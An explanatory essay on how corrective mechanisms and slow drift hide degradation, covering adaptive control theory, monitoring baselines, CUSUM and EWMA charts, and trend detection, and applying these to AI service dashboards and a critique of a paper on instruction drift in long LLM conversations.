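The wheel was in plain view, but the captain did not regularly scan it and did not have his hands on it. By 10:14:00 the heading had changed by only about 4°. According to the NTSB, the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". Under the airline's training manual, he should have trimmed the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred and then disengaged the autopilot. A pilot who follows that procedure uses the wheel's position to measure how much the autopilot is correcting, and removes that correction before taking over.

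Masking explains only part of the accident. The airspeed was visibly falling throughout, and from about 10:14 the roll showed on an instrument beside the airspeed indicator. The captain was so absorbed by the falling speed that he missed the roll. The NTSB named his preoccupation and failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

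When he finally disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, the wheel returned to centre within about four seconds and the remaining correction vanished. Similarly, resetting u to zero on day 100 in the numerical example would remove the correction and make the metric jump from 0.02 to 1.

### A gain that only rises

The autopilot's limits were fixed, but an adaptive controller also changes its own rule as it runs, because the system's exact response is not known at the start. It does this by adjusting quantities called parameters, including gains, which set the strength of a correction. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a slow instability in adaptive control that appears as a drift and does not occur in feedback with fixed parameters.

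The standard rule, which Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, set out for systems of any size, shows the mechanism already in its smallest version. Let x be the error, k the gain, v a constant disturbance and γ the speed of adaptation:

dx/dt = −kx + v

dk/dt = γx²

A square is never negative, so the gain can only rise. Without a disturbance, x dies out quickly enough for k to level off. With one, x never quite reaches zero. The error is then about v/k, which makes the gain grow roughly as the cube root of 3γv²t. With γ and v both equal to 1:

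| Time | Gain k | Error x |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 9,000 | 30 | 0.033 |
| 9,000,000 | 300 | 0.0033 |

The error keeps shrinking while the gain grows without limit, though ever more slowly, like the harmonic series. Engineers call this parameter drift. It is harmless in these two equations, but a real machine has delays and vibrations that the equations leave out, and a high enough gain will make the machine oscillate.

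### From a quiet period to a burst

Parameters can also drift because the data no longer tie them down. Annaswamy and Fradkov take an example from work by Anderson, in which a controller has to hold y at 1. If we set the two unknown constants of the system to 1, it becomes

y(t+1) = (1 − θ1)y(t) + θ2

where θ1 and θ2 are the controller's parameters. The ideal values are θ1 = θ2 = 1, which remove any deviation in a single step. But if y is already at 1, it stays there for any pair with θ1 = θ2. The tracking error is zero for all of them, and an estimator that learns from the error has no reason to prefer one to another.

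The pairs differ a great deal in how they respond to a disturbance. Here is what remains of a deviation of 0.01 after 50 steps if the parameters do not change:

| θ1 = θ2 | Factor per step | Deviation after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.00005 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 1.2 |

Small disturbances can push the two parameters along this line. Nothing pulls them back, and the error shows no sign of the drift until they come close to 2, where the factor reaches −1. Another small disturbance then makes y swing up and down by growing amounts, which is called a burst.

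The burst also ends on its own. The swings give the estimator varied data again, so the estimator moves the parameters back to a stable pair and y returns to 1. The drift can then start over, so a level metric after a burst is poor evidence that anyone has fixed the cause.

What the quiet period lacks is the variety of inputs that control engineers call persistent excitation. To define it exactly, collect the signals that multiply the parameters into a vector φ, here (−y, 1), where 1 is the target. The inputs are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

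φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ + φ(t+1)φ(t+1)ᵀ + ... + φ(t+T)φ(t+T)ᵀ ≥ αI

where I is the identity matrix. In words, every window must contain at least a fixed amount of variation in every direction. While y sits at 1, φ is always (−1, 1). It has no component in the direction (1, 1), in which both parameters rise together, and that is the direction of the drift. If the target alternated between 1 and 2 and y followed it, φ would alternate between (−1, 2) and (−2, 1), and any two neighbouring steps would satisfy the condition with α = 1.

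In the standard undisturbed problems that Annaswamy and Fradkov review, parameter estimates converge to their true values if and only if there is persistent excitation. Good tracking does not require it, so a controller can bring the error to zero with the wrong parameters, and doing so removes the variation that would have corrected them. When there are disturbances, the excitation must also be large relative to them.

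Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, analysed bursts in several widely used algorithms and suggested feeding in signals with many different frequencies. These signals make the system somewhat less steady, although the controller's purpose is to keep it steady. The control theorist Feldbaum had described this dilemma in 1960, noting that a controller of an uncertain system has to probe it in order to learn but also has to be cautious. In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, Anderson adds that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change that the adaptive algorithm computes may itself cause instability.

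*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that, for a wide class of estimators, the severity of the worst burst depends on the size of the inputs and the range of parameter values considered possible, but does not shrink to zero as the disturbance does. A smaller disturbance may just take longer to do the same damage.

In Tsakalis's simulation, the controller received a small, varied command for 85 time units while a disturbance acted like a strong extra brake on the output. The controller learned to push against the brake. Then the disturbance stopped and the command grew larger for 15 time units. Without the brake, the learned push made the loop unstable, and the error burst. The bursts persisted when Tsakalis repeated the cycle. Although the command in the 85-unit drift phase was varied enough for learning, the controller learned the system and the disturbance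 together as if they were one thing, which caused the bursts.

### Drift in flight and on a beam

Parameters can also drift in hardware while the metric stays good. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (Chee, Oveissi and colleagues, 2023) describes flying a quadcopter along a winding path with a fixed autopilot and four adaptive ones. When adjusting their pitch-rate gains, three of the adaptive autopilots ignored small errors in the pitch rate, the speed at which the nose tips up or down. The fourth had no such protection.

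All four adaptive autopilots followed the path about equally well, and better than the fixed one. But the gains of the unprotected autopilot drifted, and its pitch oscillated rapidly between 20 and 50 seconds into the flight. Pitch-rate error clearly distinguished it from the other three, but position error, the metric closest to the purpose of the flight, did not. In earlier work by the same group, drifting gains had eventually made the autopilot fail.

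Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026), in *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, tried stopping a controller from learning once it worked well. They shook a half-metre aluminium beam 20 times a second and had an adaptive controller drive a second shaker to cancel the movement at the tip. With adaptation left on, the controller first suppressed the vibration, but then its parameters drifted and the vibration grew again. In other runs, the controller froze its parameters whenever a running average of the vibration fell below a threshold, and the parameters stayed bounded and the vibration stayed low.

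The rule uses an average because a vibration passes through zero twice in every cycle, so a rule based on single readings would keep switching learning on and off. In the experiment, the average covered roughly the last ten readings, or one cycle. Paredes Salazar and Goel tested one beam at one frequency and left mathematical guarantees to future work. A frozen controller will not adapt to any change in the beam that leaves the average below the threshold.

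### What the remedies cost

The older remedies change the adaptation rule. A dead zone stops adjustment while the error is small, as in the three protected quadcopter autopilots. Leakage steadily pulls the parameters back towards zero or some other default. Projection keeps them inside a range that the designer sets in advance. Any of the three can halt the runaway gain in the earlier example at k = 10, at the price of a permanent error of 0.1:

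| Remedy | Setting that stops the gain at 10 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Ignore errors below 0.1 | May stop useful learning; needs an estimate of the disturbance |
| Leakage | Subtract 0.001k from dk/dt | Pulls parameters away from correct values too |
| Projection | Cap k at 10 | Needs safe limits, which may be hard to know |

Tsakalis's simulation shows the drawbacks. Projection alone did not prevent the bursts, because the permitted range included values that made the loop unstable. A dead zone made the bursts much smaller but increased the error during phases with a large command and no disturbance, when the other controllers had something to learn. Tsakalis got the best results by using the data to shrink the permitted range during the run, but that method's guarantees hold only for a system that does not itself change.

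If the true system changes, even a dead zone cannot guarantee a small worst-case error. During a quiet period, the system's real parameters may move in a direction that doesn't affect the error. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this drift, which shows up in the error only when the inputs change.

A related precaution applies to saturation, when a controller commands more than the equipment can deliver. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe feeding the shortfall into the adaptation rule as a known disturbance, so that the rule does not adjust the parameters in response to the resulting error. The shortfall is also worth logging because it stays at zero until the correction reaches its limit.

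### Filters, retries and self-correction

Many AI services also have correctors. An output filter blocks or rewrites bad answers, a retry rule reruns the model when an automatic check fails, and a model may repair its own errors mid-task, as Anthropic's Claude does with isolated mistakes. If a dashboard counts only the failures that reach users, these mechanisms may keep the count level while the model gets worse. This is an inference from control theory. The documented cases above concern an airliner, a quadcopter and a beam, and we would need logs from real AI services to know how often the same thing happens in them.

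Simple arithmetic suggests that the effect could be large. Suppose that a service makes up to four attempts at each request, that a perfect check catches every failed attempt, and that attempts fail independently:

| Attempts that fail | Requests that fail after four attempts | Average attempts per request |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0006% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 2.56% | 1.62 |

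When the model's own failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the number of retries per request also doubles, but a dashboard that rounds the failure rate after retries to a tenth of a percent shows zero both times. Users notice only when the model's own failure rate reaches 40%, long after it began to rise. Real retries would probably work less well than this, because a request that fails once is likely to fail again.

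A team should therefore track the amount of correction as well as the result. It can measure each filter's intervention rate, the number of retries, and the tokens used per task, which rise when a model does more repair work. It should also know the limit for each measure, such as the maximum number of retries or the token budget, and track how many tasks reach it. As with the control wheel, the distance to the limit matters more than whether the result still looks normal.

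Tokens per task also rise when users bring harder problems or when a developer lets the model reason for longer. The intervention rate may fall because the model has improved or because the filter has stopped recognising the model's errors. If the same filter supplies the failure count, that count will miss those errors too. Running a fixed set of tasks with the correctors switched off would help to separate these explanations. It would also show how many failures users would face if somebody removed a filter or cut the retry budget to save money.

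Teams may not know about every corrector they have, since a software library can retry failed calls by default. To find these correctors, teams can adapt the test for hidden controllers by making a known share of calls fail in a test environment and checking whether the failure rate rises as much as it should. If it does not, something is correcting the failures, and its activity belongs on the dashboard.

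The counterpart of bursting in deployed AI systems is more speculative. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that bursting can arise wherever a system is identified and controlled at the same time. Retraining Composer on users' reactions is somewhat similar. If most users ask for similar things, their reactions give little information about how the model should handle unusual requests, and its behaviour on those could drift while the scores stay level. A sudden change in what users ask for would then correspond to the new command in Tsakalis's simulation. Testing each version on a varied set of tasks could reveal the drift beforehand, but would not stop it unless the results also fed into the training.

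## Slow trends, short windows and moving baselines

A metric can measure the right thing, with nothing correcting it, and still look level because its trend is slow compared with its noise. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of requests and its operator checks 1,000 requests a day. Sampling alone gives the measured daily rate a standard deviation s of about 0.95 percentage points. If the true rate rises by r = 0.02s a day, or about 0.02 percentage points, then after a year it has risen by 7.3s, to about 17%.

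### What a trend adds to the variance

Over n days, the trend contributes the values r, 2r, 3r, ..., nr. The variance of the whole numbers from 1 to n is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean:

(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6 − (n + 1)²/4 = (n² − 1)/12

Multiplying the numbers by r multiplies their variance by r². The noise is independent of the trend, so on average the two variances add up:

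variance in the window ≈ s² + r²(n² − 1)/12

For n = 30 and r = 0.02s, the trend adds 0.03s², which raises the standard deviation by 1.5%. Nobody would notice, because a standard deviation estimated from 30 readings is typically off by about 13% anyway. The trend's share grows with the square of the window length:

| Window | Rise in standard deviation due to the trend | Typical error of the estimate without a trend |
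|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.08% | 29% |
| 30 days | 1.5% | 13% |
| 90 days | 13% | 7.5% |
| 365 days | 133% | 3.7% |

The same series is therefore steady on a monthly chart and plainly not steady on a yearly one.

### Three baselines for one series

Comparing averages works better than watching the variance, but the result depends on the reference data used as the baseline. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) distinguishes reference windows that stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide along with the data.

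Suppose a team compares the last 7 days with the 30 days before them. The score z is the gap between the two averages divided by the standard error of that gap. If nothing is drifting, z falls outside ±3 in only 0.27% of tests. With the trend of 0.02s per day, the centres of the two windows are 18.5 days apart, so the expected gap is 18.5 × 0.02s = 0.37s. The standard error is s√(1/7 + 1/30) = 0.42s, so z averages 0.88. It will still average 0.88 after ten years because both windows move forward with time.

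If the baseline is instead the first 30 days, the standard error is the same but the distance between the centres grows by a day every day. The average score passes 3 once they are about 63 days apart, which happens around day 82. A baseline of all earlier days comes out in between:

| Day | Previous 30 days | All earlier days | First 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 82 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
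| 180 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 365 | 0.9 | 9.6 | 16.5 |

The sliding baseline will occasionally raise an alarm. A score that averages 0.88 exceeds 3 in about 1.7% of tests, or roughly once a year with weekly testing. But the following week's score will probably be unremarkable, and the team may well attribute the alarm to chance.

In effect, replacing a fixed baseline with a sliding one means measuring how fast the metric is moving instead of how far it has moved. The sliding score would average 3 only if the trend reached 0.068s a day, or 25s a year. Longer windows lower that threshold. With two adjacent W-day windows, the gap is rW and its standard error is s√(2/W), so the average score grows as W^1.5. For r = 0.02s, the average score is 0.26 with 7-day windows and 3.1 with 36-day windows. Long windows react more slowly to a sudden break, though. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026)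 describes the same trade-off, in which small windows are better at detecting sudden drift but may miss gradual change.

Commercial monitoring services offer both kinds of baseline, and a team that accepts the default may get a sliding one. According to Microsoft's *Monitor the performance of models deployed to production*, the ready-made configuration compares new data with recent production data. A worked example in Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* compares 7 days of data with the previous 24 days, which would give an average score of 0.72 here. The same guide recommends training data as the baseline for drift in a model's inputs.

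The sample schedule in Google Cloud's *Run monitoring jobs* compares the last 24 hours with the 24 hours before, so the expected difference is only one day's drift. By contrast, Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes an older version that calculates its baseline when someone creates the monitoring job and recalculates it only if the training dataset changes. These services mostly compare whole distributions instead of averages, but a short time between the windows limits them in the same way. Comparing each new version of Composer only with the previous one would also create a sliding baseline.

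### Keeping both baselines

A moving baseline avoids some problems with a fixed one. Many patterns are seasonal, so a fixed baseline from January may set off alarms every summer. Metrics may also change for good reasons, such as new customers or a new feature. The score against a fixed baseline then stays high, and people soon ignore the constant alarm. A fixed baseline also has sampling error. The average of the first 30 days is typically off by 0.18s, which shifts every later comparison in the same direction.

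The choice between a sliding and a fixed drift test may depend mainly on the data and the available computing power. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) ran a sliding version of its test on a dataset from Harvard Dataverse and a fixed version on a benchmark from the online retailer Trendyol. The fixed version required substantially less computation.

A team can use both a fixed baseline and a sliding one. Popmon's *Reference types* explains that the open-source tool supports static and rolling references. The sliding baseline would catch sudden breaks, and the fixed one would catch accumulated drift. When a legitimate change makes the fixed baseline obsolete, someone replaces it and records the date, the reason and the size of the jump.

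The team has to add up the shifts between successive baselines. If it replaces the baseline every month and accepts a shift of 0.6s each time, the metric will have moved by 7.3s after a year, although no single decision looked serious. A limit on the total distance from the first approved baseline would force a review before then.

For seasonal metrics, the same week of the previous year is a useful extra baseline. The trend has moved the metric by 7.3s over that year, and the standard error for two 7-day windows is 0.53s, so the average score is about 14. This comparison needs a year of data. Running a fixed set of test tasks removes seasonal effects immediately because the inputs never change, but the set will not include new kinds of request.

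### Charts that accumulate evidence

Factories have dealt with small shifts in their processes for a century. Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in 1924. It plots each reading against two limits, often three standard deviations either side of a target, and a reading outside them triggers an alarm. Engineers judge such a chart by its average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. That average should be high while nothing has changed and low after a shift.

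In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, Lucas and Saccucci (1990) calculated these run lengths for independent, normally distributed readings. With limits at 3.09s, a Shewhart chart gives a false alarm every 500 readings on average. If the mean rises by 1s, the chart takes an average of 54.6 readings to detect it. The chart tests each reading separately, so a single reading has to land 2.09s above the new mean, however many moderately high readings came before. Extra alarm rules, such as one for runs of high readings, shorten the delay, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that they also make false alarms much more frequent.

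The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps the evidence from earlier readings. Page proposed it in 1954, and *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives its usual form:

U(i) = max(0, U(i−1) + X(i) − μ0 − K)

X(i) is the new reading, μ0 the target and K an allowance. The sum U starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when U exceeds a limit H. While the mean is on target, each reading lowers U by K on average. The maximum stops U from going below zero, so a long run of readings at or below target cannot offset a later rise. If the mean rises by more than K, the excess accumulates. With K = 0.5s and H = 5s, a rise of 1s adds 0.5s per reading, and U reaches the limit after about ten readings. A second sum detects falls in the same way. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, K should be half the size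 of the shift that the chart is meant to detect fastest.

The EWMA chart, an exponentially weighted moving average, gives old readings gradually less weight:

Z(i) = λY(i) + (1 − λ)Z(i−1)

Here Y(i) is the new reading and λ is its weight. With λ = 1, this is a Shewhart chart. With λ = 0.25, the standard deviation of Z settles at s√(λ/(2 − λ)) = 0.38s, so limits set at three times that value are 1.134s from the target. Averaging reduces the noise, but Z eventually reflects the full size of a lasting shift. After a lasting rise of 1s, Z fluctuates around 1s above the target, so a small random increase takes it over the limit.

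Lucas and Saccucci's tables give the average number of readings before an alarm:

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart | CUSUM (K = 0.5s, H = 5s) | EWMA (λ = 0.25) | EWMA (λ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 465 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25s | 374 | 139 | 170 | 84 |
| 0.5s | 201 | 38 | 48 | 29 |
| 1s | 55 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 2s | 7.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| 3s | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Lucas and Saccucci found little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA charts. Because a Shewhart chart detects large shifts faster, they suggest supplementing an EWMA chart with wide limits for single readings, set at 4 to 4.5 standard deviations.

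These figures are for sudden shifts, but the charts also detect trends. In the running example without noise, the CUSUM starts to climb after day 25, when the metric has risen by 0.5s, and passes its limit on day 47. Noise usually triggers the alarm earlier, because it keeps the sum above zero before the climb begins. A chart built for linear trends can do better. In *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, such a chart performed best overall of five designs in the limit where false alarms become very rare.

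All of this requires a fixed μ0, which is normally a target or the mean of an initial period. Suppose instead that the monitoring software recalculates μ0 every day from the previous 30 days. The expected difference between a new reading and μ0 is then 15.5 × 0.02s = 0.31s. This is less than the allowance of 0.5s, so the sum keeps falling back towards zero however far the metric has moved.

Researchers recommend these charts for medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes versions that use pre-deployment values as the baseline. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied CUSUM to a model's sensitivity, the share of actual cancers it finds, in simulations with 200 batches of 1,000 cases. The chart detected lasting drops quickly. In a clinic, detection would have to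 wait for confirmed diagnoses, which are needed to calculate sensitivity.

False alarms also multiply with the number of charts. One false alarm in 500 daily readings means one every 16 months for a single metric, but one every five days for a hundred unrelated metrics. (Newer methods include ADWIN, which adjusts its own window length, and e-processes, which a team can check at any time without inflating false alarms.)

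### What a level record can exclude

Suppose instead that no alarm has sounded and a line fitted to the last 30 days is flat. How large a trend could there still be? The variance of a fitted slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances of the days from the middle of the window. That sum is n times the variance of the numbers from 1 to n, so the earlier formula gives

standard error of the slope = s√(12/(n(n² − 1)))

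For 30 days this is 0.021s a day, slightly more than the trend in the example. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way. These are the trends that remain possible when the fitted line is exactly flat:

| Length of record | Trend still possible, per year |
|---|---|
| 7 days | ±135s |
| 30 days | ±15s |
| 90 days | ±2.9s |
| 180 days | ±1.0s |
| 365 days | ±0.36s |

In the example, an error rate that looks flat over a month could be rising by as much as 14 percentage points a year, compared with about a third of a point a year if it looks flat over a full year.

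The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n^1.5, because a longer record has more readings and spreads them over a longer period. Recording for four times as many days divides the bound by eight, while checking four times as many requests a day halves it at best, when sampling is the only source of noise. Lucas and Saccucci make a related point about chemical plants, where taking several samples at once reduces the short-term variation but not the variation between sampling times. For an AI service, variation between sampling times would include day-to-day changes in what users ask.

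Before it starts monitoring, a team can rearrange the formula to estimate how long a given trend will take to detect. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, treat a trend as detected when its estimate exceeds two standard errors. For a 90% chance of detection, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard errors. By this rule, the trend of 0.02s a day takes 69 days to detect, and one a tenth as steep takes 320. Water-quality programmes use similar calculations to check whether a monitoring plan could detect the improvement expected from a project, as Spooner, Dressing and Meals (2011) describe in *Minimum detectable change analysis*, a guide for the US Environmental Protection Agency.

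A test that finds no significant trend does not show that there is none, though people often read it that way. Dixon and Pechmann (2005), in *A statistical test to show negligible trend*, reverse the burden of proof. An ecologist first states which trends are negligible, for example any that would take at least 20 years to halve or double a population. The null hypothesis is that the trend lies outside this range, and it must be rejected before the ecologist can conclude that the trend is negligible. Among four amphibian populations they analysed, one showed significant evidence of a negligible trend.

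A team with a dashboard can apply a version of Cochrane's advice by deciding beforehand how much drift matters. Suppose the team considers drift of up to 1s a year negligible and tests at the 5% level whether drift is within that limit. Even a perfectly flat fitted line would not pass until about day 163. If the true trend is zero, the team needs about 259 days of data for a 90% chance of passing.

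### Noise that carries over

The calculations so far assume that each day's noise is independent of the previous day's. This is often untrue of real metrics. A holiday or a product launch may change users' requests for several days, so high readings tend to follow high readings, a pattern called autocorrelation. In the simplest model, each day's noise is φ times the previous day's plus a fresh shock. The earlier series with a pull towards zero followed this model, with φ equal to 0.9.

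Positive autocorrelation creates stretches that look like trends and makes averages less reliable. With φ = 0.5, the typical error of a 7-day average is 0.59s, compared with 0.38s for independent noise. Tests and control charts that assume independence therefore give too many false alarms.

For a fitted slope, Weatherhead and colleagues show that the standard error grows by a factor of about √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), if the overall scatter s stays the same:

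| φ | Multiplier | Yearly trend still possible after a flat year | Days to detect 0.02s a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ±0.36s | 69 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | ±0.62s | 99 |
| 0.9 | 4.36 | about ±1.5s | about 180 |

An analyst who ignores autocorrelation will therefore claim to have ruled out trends that the data still allow. In one of Weatherhead and colleagues' calculations, detecting a trend of 5% a decade in monthly environmental data takes 23.4 years of records when the noise has an autocorrelation of φ = 0.5, but would take only 16.3 years if the noise were independent.

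The team also has to estimate φ, which takes longer than estimating s. For ozone readings from Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that a 13.6-year record was needed. If they had estimated φ from only two years of data, the uncertainty in φ alone would have left the answer anywhere between 9 and 20 years.

Analysts may disagree about which model of the noise is right. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Naturally Trendy*, note that people seldom dispute the size of an observed trend in river flow or temperature, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process behind the data. As φ approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit and the noise becomes a random walk. Tests for mean reversion check whether the series tends to return to its mean at all.

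Changing the measuring instrument also makes trends harder to detect. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that a sudden jump in level, such as one from replacing a sensor, can lengthen the necessary record by 50% or more, because the analyst has to estimate the jump along with the trend. For AI systems, the instrument may be another model that grades the answers. If a team replaces that grader halfway through the year, it should have both graders score the same answers for a while, so that it can measure the jump directly instead of inferring it from a series that may also be drifting.

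## Telling a return to equilibrium from noise in long conversations

A conversation with a language model gives a much shorter record than a year of daily readings. The model's weights stay fixed, so the only part of its state that changes is the text it has read and written so far. Users often find that a model stops following its first instructions as this text grows, and it matters whether this drift levels off or continues. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that it levels off. Part of their evidence is that their metric tends to fall after high readings and rise after low ones, but pure noise does this too.

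### The case for an equilibrium

Dongre and colleagues compare a test model with GPT-4.1, which stands in for a model that keeps to the user's goal. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The KL divergence D measures how far the test model's probabilities q are from GPT-4.1's probabilities p after the same conversation:

D = Σ q log(q/p)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and D is zero only if the two models assign identical probabilities. If drift accumulates, D should increase with each turn.

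Dongre and colleagues tested two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2 7B on two tasks. In the first, the model rewrites a passage over eight turns. It must always produce three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user makes requests that conflict with this, such as adding a personal anecdote. The second task uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with the tested model playing a customer who has a fixed goal and profile. In some runs, the researchers restated the original instructions twice during the conversation.

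D did not grow without limit in either task. In τ-bench, the reminders lowered its average by 6% to 12%, and OpenAI's o1 model, acting as a judge, gave higher scores on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | KL divergence | With reminders | Judge score | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

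To check for a force that pulls D back, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t) + noise

A negative slope b means that D tends to fall from high levels and rise from low ones. They read this as a restoring force and take −a/b, the level at which the expected change is zero, as the equilibrium. In all six regressions, b was negative, and it stayed negative when they resampled the conversations. They conclude that drift is an equilibrium that reminders can shift, not an inevitable decay.

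### What noise alone would give

Now suppose that nothing pulls D back, and each reading is a fixed level plus fresh, independent noise e with standard deviation s. The change between readings is then

D(t+1) − D(t) = e(t+1) − e(t)

The same e(t) that raises the current reading D(t) is subtracted in the change. The covariance between the reading and the change is −s² and the variance of D(t) is s², so the slope b is −1. The change has variance 2s², and the line explains half of it, so R² is 0.5 and the correlation is about −0.71. The supposed equilibrium, −a/b, is the average reading.

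In short records, b comes out lower still. The slope equals φ − 1, where φ is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn. The statistician Maurice Kendall showed in 1954 that estimates of φ from n pairs of readings are too low by about (1 + 3φ)/n on average. Eight turns give seven pairs, so independent noise should give an average b of about −1.14. These are the published results:

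| Series | Slope b | R² | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.957 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.250 | 0.63 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.049 | 0.49 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.007 | 0.28 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.432 | 0.72 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.444 | 0.54 | 17.6 |

The median slope is −1.15 and the median R² is 0.52, almost exactly what noise would give. Each regression also seems to rest on a single series of eight readings. The paper reports a rank correlation for each, and all six are multiples of 1/28, as rank correlations from seven pairs must be. (Dongre and colleagues describe these correlations as below −0.7, but two of them are −0.32 and −0.54.)

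GPT-4.1 is a useful check because it is also the reference model. Given the same conversation, its KL divergence from itself should be zero at every turn, so its readings are presumably measurement noise. The regression still gives a "restoring force" of ordinary strength and an equilibrium of 1.8.

The last row is a problem for the theory even if the slopes are accurate. In the paper's linear model, b = −2.444 means that a deviation is multiplied by −1.444 at each turn. It switches sign and grows by 44% each time, reaching 13 times its original size after seven turns. A more likely explanation for this slope is that seven pairs, with two reminders among them, are too few to estimate it.

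Dongre and colleagues also say that reminders consistently lower the equilibrium, but the estimate for the 70B model rises from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders. That rise probably means little, because it is small compared with the scatter of four to five units around the fitted lines. Their theoretical bound is also flawed. It limits the distance from equilibrium to a term that shrinks to zero plus (ε − δ)/(1 − λ), where ε is the largest noise, δ the average strength of the reminders and λ a number between 0 and 1. When reminders are stronger than the noise, as the researchers recommend, the limit eventually becomes negative, which is impossible for a distance.

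None of this shows that D was rising. Independent noise around a fixed level is well behaved, and the plots and averages do suggest that D stayed roughly level for eight to ten turns. But the regression can't distinguish this from a climb. Suppose that D rises by half a noise unit a turn:

D(t) = 0.5st + e(t)

Using the formula for a trend in a short window, the trend adds 0.25s² × (7² − 1)/12 = s² to the variance of D over seven readings. That doubles the variance while the covariance stays near −s², so b is about −0.5. The estimated equilibrium is only about s above the average of the seven readings. After 50 turns, D has risen by 25s, yet fitting the latest seven pairs would again give an apparent restoring force and a nearby equilibrium.

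The judge scores, which improved by 0.5 to 0.7 points in τ-bench, are better evidence, but they suggest only that restating a goal helps. Another table in the paper gives gains of 0.2 to 0.6 from much higher starting scores, and the paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. A reminder could help just as much if the model would otherwise drift without limit, so these gains don't show a return to equilibrium.

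### The unit-root problem

A random walk has φ = 1 and therefore b = 0. Statisticians say such a series has a unit root. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published the standard test for a unit root in 1979, and it uses the same regression as Dongre and colleagues. The analyst divides b by its standard error and checks whether the ratio is lower than a random walk would normally produce.

Ordinary statistical tables are wrong here because of the bias Kendall described. For a random walk with seven pairs, his approximation puts the average estimate of b at −4/7, or −0.57, although the true value is zero. Dickey and Fuller therefore worked out separate limits. At the 5% level, the ratio must fall below about −2.9 in a long record, compared with −1.65 in an ordinary one-sided test, and below roughly −3.5 in a record as short as this one.

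With seven pairs, the ratio follows from R²:

ratio = −√(5R²/(1 − R²))

The six published regressions give ratios from −1.4 to −3.6. The test narrowly rules out a random walk for the 8B model without reminders, but cannot rule one out for the other five series.

The test gets better at detecting a pull only slowly as conversations get longer. If a tenth of each deviation disappears at every turn, as in the earlier series with a pull, the true slope of −0.1 is only about 2.3 standard errors from zero even with 100 turns, so the test will usually miss the pull. Measurement noise causes the opposite error. It pushes b towards −1, as in the earlier calculation, so the test too often rejects a true random walk.

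### Drift over dozens and hundreds of turns

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that AI agents move further from their early behaviour rather than returning to equilibrium. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several agents share a task, and used an index of twelve measures to compare their behaviour with their first 20 interactions. The index fell below 0.85, Rath's threshold for detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions. Its decline sped up from 0.08 per 50 interactions at the start to 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

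These results come from a simulation, not from deployed agents. Rath modelled the agents' behaviour and set the correct answers through the simulation's parameters, so the acceleration follows from the assumptions. It is not evidence of runaway drift, just as a negative slope is not evidence of a restoring force, but it would be a useful prediction to test.

Researchers have also measured real models in long conversations. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), three models went through the same 40 scenarios, which tested whether they retained what had been established earlier:

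| Turn | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 92.5% | 47.5% |
| 30 | 97.5% | 87.5% | 40% |
| 50 | 95% | 82.5% | 32.5% |

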